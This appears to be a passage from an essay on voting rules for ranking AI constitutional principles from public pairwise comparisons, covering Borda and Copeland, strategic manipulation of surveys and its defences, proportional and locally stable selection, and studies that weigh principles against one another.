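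Participants can influence the list if they can add statements. Under Borda, a new statement helps A against C whenever more raters prefer A to it than prefer C to it. A's supporters could add a deliberately worse version of A, such as "admit uncertainty in every sentence". If all seven raters place it just below A, A wins by 16 to 15. But if the new version is as good as A and raters split evenly between the two, A has only 12.5 wins and C still leads with 15.

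Recruiting voters can also change the result. On the original list, one more rater with the order A, B, C would put A ahead by 11 to 10. Reversing the majority for C over A would take four more. Discouraging voters can also change turnout, and Baum mentions election tactics such as telling opponents the wrong day to vote.

Finally, people can misreport their preferences, as two of C's supporters could do to beat A in the five-rater example. Choosing another rule won't fully solve this, because Gibbard and Satterthwaite, whom Baum cites, showed that under common conditions no voting system can remove the incentive to vote tactically.

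### Defences and their costs

Baum notes that outsiders may also hack a system or put improper pressure on its designers, so organisers need ordinary security as well as a good voting rule. All Our Ideas chooses the pairs itself and counts only the first click if someone clicks several times before the next pair loads. It also shows the results on a separate screen, which reduces the influence of other people's choices on voters.

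Salganik and Levy did not require a login because it might have discouraged some people more than others. The site instead counts each browser session as a respondent and ends a session after ten minutes without activity. One person can therefore count as several by returning later or deleting cookies. In the New York survey, a fault on the site also recorded 52 real sessions as 710, an error they corrected before their analysis. They don't believe anyone manipulated that survey on a large scale, but they acknowledge that their precautions can't stop every form of manipulation.

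Recruiting a sample gives organisers more control over who votes than sharing an open link. Capping each person's answers would limit the influence of heavy users, but it can waste a lot of data. If Salganik and Levy had kept only the first ten responses from each person and dropped anyone who gave fewer, they would have lost about three-quarters of the responses in both surveys they studied. Organisers could instead keep every answer but give each respondent the same total weight. This makes the scores less precise, because people who answered only a few questions count as much as those who answered hundreds.

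Organisers can collect suggestions, merge duplicates and finalise the list before voting starts. In the New York survey and a similar one on education, officials rejected duplicates along with inappropriate suggestions. This screening also gives officials power over the result. Publishing the rejected statements with reasons would let others check how officials used that power. As a further safeguard, people with no access to the votes could decide which statements to merge.

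To test how much a ranking depends on the list, organisers can remove each statement in turn, recalculate the ranking and report any changes near the top. With the seven raters, removing either B or B′ puts C back in first place. The test needs no measure of similarity, but it can miss larger clusters of similar statements. If the list contained B and two rewordings, A would stay ahead after any one of them was removed. Organisers should therefore also try removing groups of statements on the same subject.

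They can also announce the question, the method of choosing pairs and the aggregation rule before voting starts. This prevents them from choosing a rule after seeing the votes, but they could still choose one that they expect to favour their side.

Some attempts to change the result are acceptable. Baum's definition of manipulation includes education, persuasion and encouraging more people to take part. A campaign that brings disabled users into a survey on accessibility may change the ranking and make it more representative. Baum argues that designers need a separate ethical standard to tell good manipulation from bad, and that they can't derive it from the public's combined values because the standard affects what those values turn out to be.

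## Divided raters and the choice of a set of principles

Suppose a survey covers six principles. Three favour caution: P1 ("decline dangerous requests"), P2 ("warn users about risks") and P3 ("refer users to experts"). The other three favour frankness: Q1 ("give direct answers"), Q2 ("let adults decide for themselves") and Q3 ("don't lecture"). Sixty per cent of raters rank them P1, P2, P3, Q1, Q2, Q3. The other 40% rank them Q1, Q2, Q3, P1, P2, P3.

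| Principle | Wins per cautious rater (60%) | Wins per frank rater (40%) | Average wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 5 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Q1 | 2 | 5 | 3.2 |
| P2 | 4 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Q2 | 1 | 4 | 2.2 |
| P3 | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q3 | 0 | 3 | 1.2 |

If the constitution has room for only three principles, Borda selects P1, Q1 and P2. Copeland selects P1, P2 and P3, because each P beats each Q by 60 to 40.

Under Copeland, the larger camp fills all three places, and would do so even if the split were 51 to 49. Borda gives the larger camp two places and the smaller camp one, which is close to their shares of the raters. A defender of Copeland can say that most raters prefer P3 to Q1, and that a minority has no right to overrule them.

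Borda isn't designed to give proportional shares, though. In this example, Q1 would win a place whenever the frank raters made up more than a sixth of all raters. If the cautious raters reversed their order of the Qs, Borda would select P1, P2 and Q3, the Q that the frank raters like least. Which Q represents the minority therefore depends partly on how the majority orders the principles it ranks lowest.

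### Camps that the table hides

Saravanan and colleagues recommend repeating questions and letting raters abstain, which can show whether raters are firmly divided on one pair. But these methods wouldn't show whether the people who chose P1 over Q1 also chose P2 over Q2. To find out, organisers need several answers from each rater and a record of which answers came from the same person.

If every rater has a consistent order, the table in the six-principle example happens to reveal the two camps, because no other combination of orders could have produced it. Every rater places P1 above P3. If anyone had put Q1 between them, Q1 would have won a larger share against P3 than against P1, but it won 40% against both. The same reasoning applies to the other principles.

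Most tables of pairwise results reveal less about how raters are divided. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026), Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues compare two populations that rank six language models, *a* to *f*. In one, 60% of people rank the models in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse. In the other, ten groups of equal size each have a different order. In both populations, each model beats every later one in the alphabet by 60 to 40, so the tables are identical.

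Borda, Copeland and Bradley–Terry all put *a*, *b* and *c* at the top in both populations. These three include everyone's favourite in the mixed population, but they are the three models that 40% of people like least in the population with two camps. A rule that uses only the table must choose the same three for both.

### Keeping one ranking

There is still a case for a single ranking. A developer who trains one model for everybody has to decide what it does when caution and frankness conflict, and including both camps' principles on the list doesn't settle that. Following the majority at least gives every rater an equal vote.

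Some disagreement may also disappear when the question is more specific. Haghtalab and colleagues mention a method that produces a separate ranking of language models for each prompt. A survey could ask which principle matters more for medical questions and which for political ones. Raters who seem to be opposed may agree that caution comes first in one case and frankness in the other. If they still disagree about the same case, the organisers must choose between them.

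### Support across groups

Another approach is to judge each principle by its support in the group that likes it least. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, used this idea to write guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Members of the US public wrote answers to open questions and voted on one another's answers. Each person saw only a small fraction of the answers, so software estimated the missing votes. The team then looked for the answers with the highest minimum agreement across demographic groups. GPT-4 turned these into policy clauses, which the team revised with help from experts and the public.

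Each set of guidelines took about two weeks, cost roughly $10,000 and involved more than 1,500 people. Between 75% and 81% of participants supported the final versions. Support was at least 70% to 75% in every group the team examined, including groups defined by religion, education and political party. The revisions may have contributed to this support, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the selection method. Huang and colleagues used a related measure, group-aware consensus, for their public constitution.

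With pairwise comparisons, organisers could rank principles by their lowest win share in any group. P1 wins all its comparisons among cautious raters and 40% among frank ones, so it scores 40%. Q1 also scores 40%, P2 and Q2 score 20%, and P3 and Q3 score zero. The ranking has three ties because the sizes of the groups no longer matter. A group with 5% of the raters would have as much influence as one with 95%, so the organisers have to set a minimum group size.

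Chooi, Gölz and colleagues point out in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that methods of this kind protect only groups specified beforehand. Suppose the frank camp makes up 40% of men, 40% of women, and 40% of every age group and party. Each of these groups would then produce the same ranking as the whole sample, so the frank camp would get no extra protection.

Chooi and colleagues instead give every possible coalition a veto that grows with its size. A coalition of 30% of raters can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to that statement. In the six-principle example, the frank camp can block anything it ranks below more than 60% of the list, which rules out P2 and P3. The cautious camp can block anything it ranks below more than 40% of the list, which rules out all the Qs and leaves only P1.

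This suits their purpose of finding a single statement that represents common ground, but it can't choose three principles for a constitution. A group's veto power also depends on the list of principles, so adding to the list can change what the group can block.

Their paper makes an unusual argument for letting near-duplicates count. In its example, a language model drafts 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. Voters regard the neutral statements as interchangeable, and a narrow majority prefers the insult to them. A voting rule that ignores duplicates would select the insult. Under a proportional veto, any group of more than 1% of voters who oppose the insult could block it, because they prefer the other 99% of the list.

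### A spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning also keeps a single list, but it estimates a spread as well as an average for each item. A second version estimates a probability for each of a set of evenly spaced values on the scale, so it can represent an item that half of people love and half hate.

A developer can use the spread to be cautious about contested items. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this by training scoring models on their mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data, then using prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. A standard model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of the prompts. The version with evenly spaced values did so for 32.1% when they used its average scores, but for 13.4% when they scored each answer by the lowest 1% of its distribution. With this more cautious scoring, its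 accuracy at judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

The same approach could rank principles. Suppose C has an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while A has an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the scores follow a normal curve, the lowest 1% fall below about −1.3 for C and 0.4 for A, so a cautious developer would put A first despite its lower average. Like Borda, the approach favours principles that few people strongly dislike, and it faces the same objection, that these principles may be bland. It also doesn't reserve a place for a minority's favourite.

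The method also cannot identify camps, in which the same people score P1, P2 and P3 highly. It uses only the winner of each comparison and treats each item's score as independent of the others. Haghtalab and colleagues' two populations would produce the same comparisons and therefore the same spreads.

### Choosing a set that represents the raters

Haghtalab and colleagues want a leaderboard of language models whose top places serve every large group of users. They use a condition called local stability. A set of *k* items is locally stable unless more than 1/*k* of people prefer the same outside item to everything in the set. The stability ratio is *k* times the largest share of people who prefer any one outside item to everything in the set, so a ratio above 1 violates the condition.

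For three places, the limit is one third. In the six-principle example, 40% of raters prefer Q1 to all three of Copeland's choices, so the ratio is 1.2 and the set fails. Borda's set passes because it includes each rater's favourite. If the cautious raters ranked the Qs in reverse order, Borda's set of P1, P2 and Q3 would fail too, since the frank raters prefer Q1 to all three.

A ranking is locally stable if its top one, top two, top three and so on all pass. Copeland's top two passes even though the frank camp dislikes both principles, because the limit for two places is 50%.

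Their method builds a set in rounds. It first chooses items that suit many people, then removes the people who are reasonably satisfied and chooses more items for the rest. It compares each person's favourite item in the chosen set with their favourite in other sets drawn from a specially designed lottery. A person counts as satisfied if they like their favourite from the chosen set at least as much in roughly a quarter of the draws.

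To produce a ranking, the method finds sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 items and so on, then lists the new items from each set in turn. A simpler variant, which adds one item per round, needs fewer people but has no strong guarantee.

The guarantee for the main method is weak on short lists. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that a set's stability ratio is at most slightly above 16, and the limit for a ranking is four times as high. Since the ratio can't exceed the number of items in the set, the limit for sets rules out nothing when a set has 16 or fewer items. For a set of 75 principles, the number in the final public constitution, it means that at most about 21% of raters prefer any given missing principle to all 75.

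The method did much better in simulations. In one test, Haghtalab and colleagues gave each camp a random ranking of 20 items. When people stayed fairly close to their camp's ranking, Bradley–Terry's top items often failed the stability condition, while the new method met it.

Another test used data from LMArena, a website where people choose between two language models' answers. Haghtalab and colleagues fitted a separate ranking of the top 20 models for each of the 20 largest categories of prompt. They then simulated users whose preferences varied around these rankings. With small variation, the Bradley–Terry ranking failed at the top four and top five. With moderate variation it failed only at the top five, and with large variation it never failed, because no large camps remained. Both new ranking methods passed at every length.

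This is limited evidence that the LMArena ranking excludes real groups of users, because the people were simulated and their camps were based on categories of prompt. Someone who uses a chatbot for both programming and poetry might prefer a different model for each task without belonging to either camp.

The stability condition applies to principles without any change to the mathematics, but its justification is weaker. Someone who consults a leaderboard can choose one model from the top three and ignore the others. A rater can't do that with a constitution, because the model also follows the principles that the rater dislikes. Local stability depends only on each person's favourite in the set, so it doesn't account for how strongly they object to the rest.

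It also guarantees little to larger groups. A constitution with nine Ps and one Q could pass even if 40% of raters preferred every available Q to every P, as long as the included Q was their favourite. A proportional rule would give them four of the ten places. Haghtalab and colleagues discuss stronger conditions of this kind, but prove that one well-known condition cannot be checked reliably even when the organisers choose which *k* items each person ranks.

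Using the method in a survey would also require new software. The method chooses each person's questions partly based on earlier answers, so organisers can't apply it to an existing file of votes. The number of questions per person grows at least in proportion to the size of the set, which could be a problem for a constitution of 75 principles, since respondents in the New York survey gave an average of about 22 answers each. The proof also assumes that everyone answers according to a fixed, consistent order of preference, which many raters may not have.

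Proportional selection is most attractive when principles are compatible. A constitution can contain both P2 and Q1, since a model can warn about a risk and still give a direct answer. If one camp wants the model to refuse a type of request and the other wants it to comply, including both principles leaves open which one the model should follow.

### Judging the set as a whole

All these methods evaluate principles individually or choose a set based on such evaluations. *Beyond Preferences*, by Henry Bell and colleagues at Duke University, tested whether these evaluations predict which constitution people want. It compared two constitutions of ten principles each. A language model inferred the first from people's choices between chatbot answers. The second, called Grounded Constitutional AI, took half its principles from the reasons people gave for such choices and half from people's general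 statements about how AI should behave.

They randomly assigned 101 participants to two surveys. In one, 51 people saw both constitutions in full:

| Question | Grounded | Inferred from choices | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which do you prefer personally? | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Which should govern AI for the US population? | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Which has better moral grounding? | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Which is more coherent? | 25 | 9 | 16 |
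| Which could a diverse community accept? | 25 | 10 | 16 |

The last three rows come from ratings that participants gave to each constitution.

The other 50 people rated single principles and showed little preference. For personal agreement, principles from the grounded constitution averaged 4.44 out of 5 and those from the other averaged 4.57. The grounded principles averaged slightly lower on all nine measures, although only the difference in fairness was statistically significant. A developer relying on these ratings would have had no reason to choose the grounded constitution, which four-fifths of people preferred.

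People mentioned factual accuracy more than any other reason for their choice of constitution, but the principle about it came only tenth of 20 when people rated principles separately. A possible explanation is that someone who sees the two lists side by side can notice that one has nothing on the subject, which a rating of a single principle can't show.

The rating format may also have contributed, since ratings can miss a preference that a direct comparison would reveal. The paper does not test single principles in pairwise comparisons.

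Whichever explanation is right, organisers can check a proposed constitution by asking people to vote on whole versions of it. Cautious raters prefer P3 to Q1 as single principles, but some may prefer the set P1, P2, Q1 to the set P1, P2, P3 if they think P1 and P2 already cover their concerns. Organisers can't learn this from rankings of single principles. Bell and colleagues also recommend that people discuss and ratify the constitutions their method produces before a developer uses them.

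### From a list to a decision

Even a list that everyone accepts doesn't determine what a model should do. Suppose a model must choose between two answers, and the highest-ranked of three relevant principles favours the first while the other two favour the second. The first answer wins if the highest-ranked principle overrides the others, but the second wins if all three count equally.

Clifford and colleagues measured how often such differences matter. They had language models infer principles from three datasets of people's choices between chatbot answers, then judge which answer each principle favoured or whether the principle was irrelevant. They combined these judgments in several ways to try to predict people's choices in new cases.

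A language model that read the whole list agreed with a majority vote of the principles only 73.4% of the time. A rule that let the highest-ranked applicable principle decide agreed with the majority vote more often, 83.4% of the time. The principles were ranked by how accurately each had predicted people's choices, not by how important people thought it was. Still, the result suggests that using the order of a list instead of a majority vote can change about one decision in six.

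Better wording improved the results, since a vague principle leaves more for the model to interpret. After Clifford and colleagues discarded poor principles and had a language model rewrite marginal ones, agreement between the model and the majority vote rose to 78.4%. The accuracy of majority voting rose from 60.7% to 64.6%, almost matching the 65.5% of the model that read the whole list.

Language models also interpreted the same principle differently. Two models that both considered a principle relevant agreed on which answer it favoured about 73% of the time, while one model agreed with itself on about 80% of repeated attempts. A developer who adopts a public ranking should therefore publish its text, the method for applying it and the model that interprets it.

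### Ranking principles by which one prevails

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) ranks principles using people's existing choices between chatbot answers, rather than direct comparisons of the principles. When two principles favour different answers, the one that favours the chosen answer gets a win. If "reject cruelty" and "be helpful" conflict in 100 cases and people choose the less cruel answer in 80 of them, "reject cruelty" wins 80 to 20.

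They then fit a Bradley–Terry model to these wins, and each principle's score is its priority weight.

Buyl and colleagues applied this to 21 principles from Anthropic's exercise with the public and two datasets on chatbot safety. They used GPT-4o to determine which answer each principle favoured. Principles conflicted in only about 15% to 20% of cases. In the rest, either all the principles that favoured an answer favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either answer.

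In the dataset from Anthropic, people gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom. The data came from a task about avoiding harm, so people had reason to choose a safe answer over a helpful one. The low ranking of free speech therefore doesn't mean that they think it is unimportant.

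The other dataset contains more direct evidence that the instructions affect the ranking. It records which answer people preferred overall, which they found more helpful and which they found safer. The ranking based on helpfulness ordered 26% of pairs of principles differently from the overall ranking, and the one based on safety differed on 32%.

The weights therefore measure something different from what people would say if asked which principle matters more. A person may consider helpfulness more important in general but choose the less helpful answer when the alternative is cruel. The weights depend on how serious the conflicts are in a particular dataset, as well as on how much people care about each principle. They also depend on GPT-4o's interpretation, and a principle gets credit for a win even if the person chose the answer for another reason. Even when the principles agreed on an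 answer, people chose against them 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's dataset and 14.4% in the other.

Observing actual conflicts between principles has an advantage over asking about them in the abstract when a developer wants to know which principle should prevail in practice. But it gives no direct evidence about principles that never conflict in the data, whereas survey respondents can compare any pair. Organisers could combine the two methods by asking people to compare principles and then showing them cases where those principles lead to different answers.

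They would still need to keep each person's answers together, because a result of 80 to 20 for "reject cruelty" could come from everyone making occasional exceptions or from a fifth of people who never choose it.
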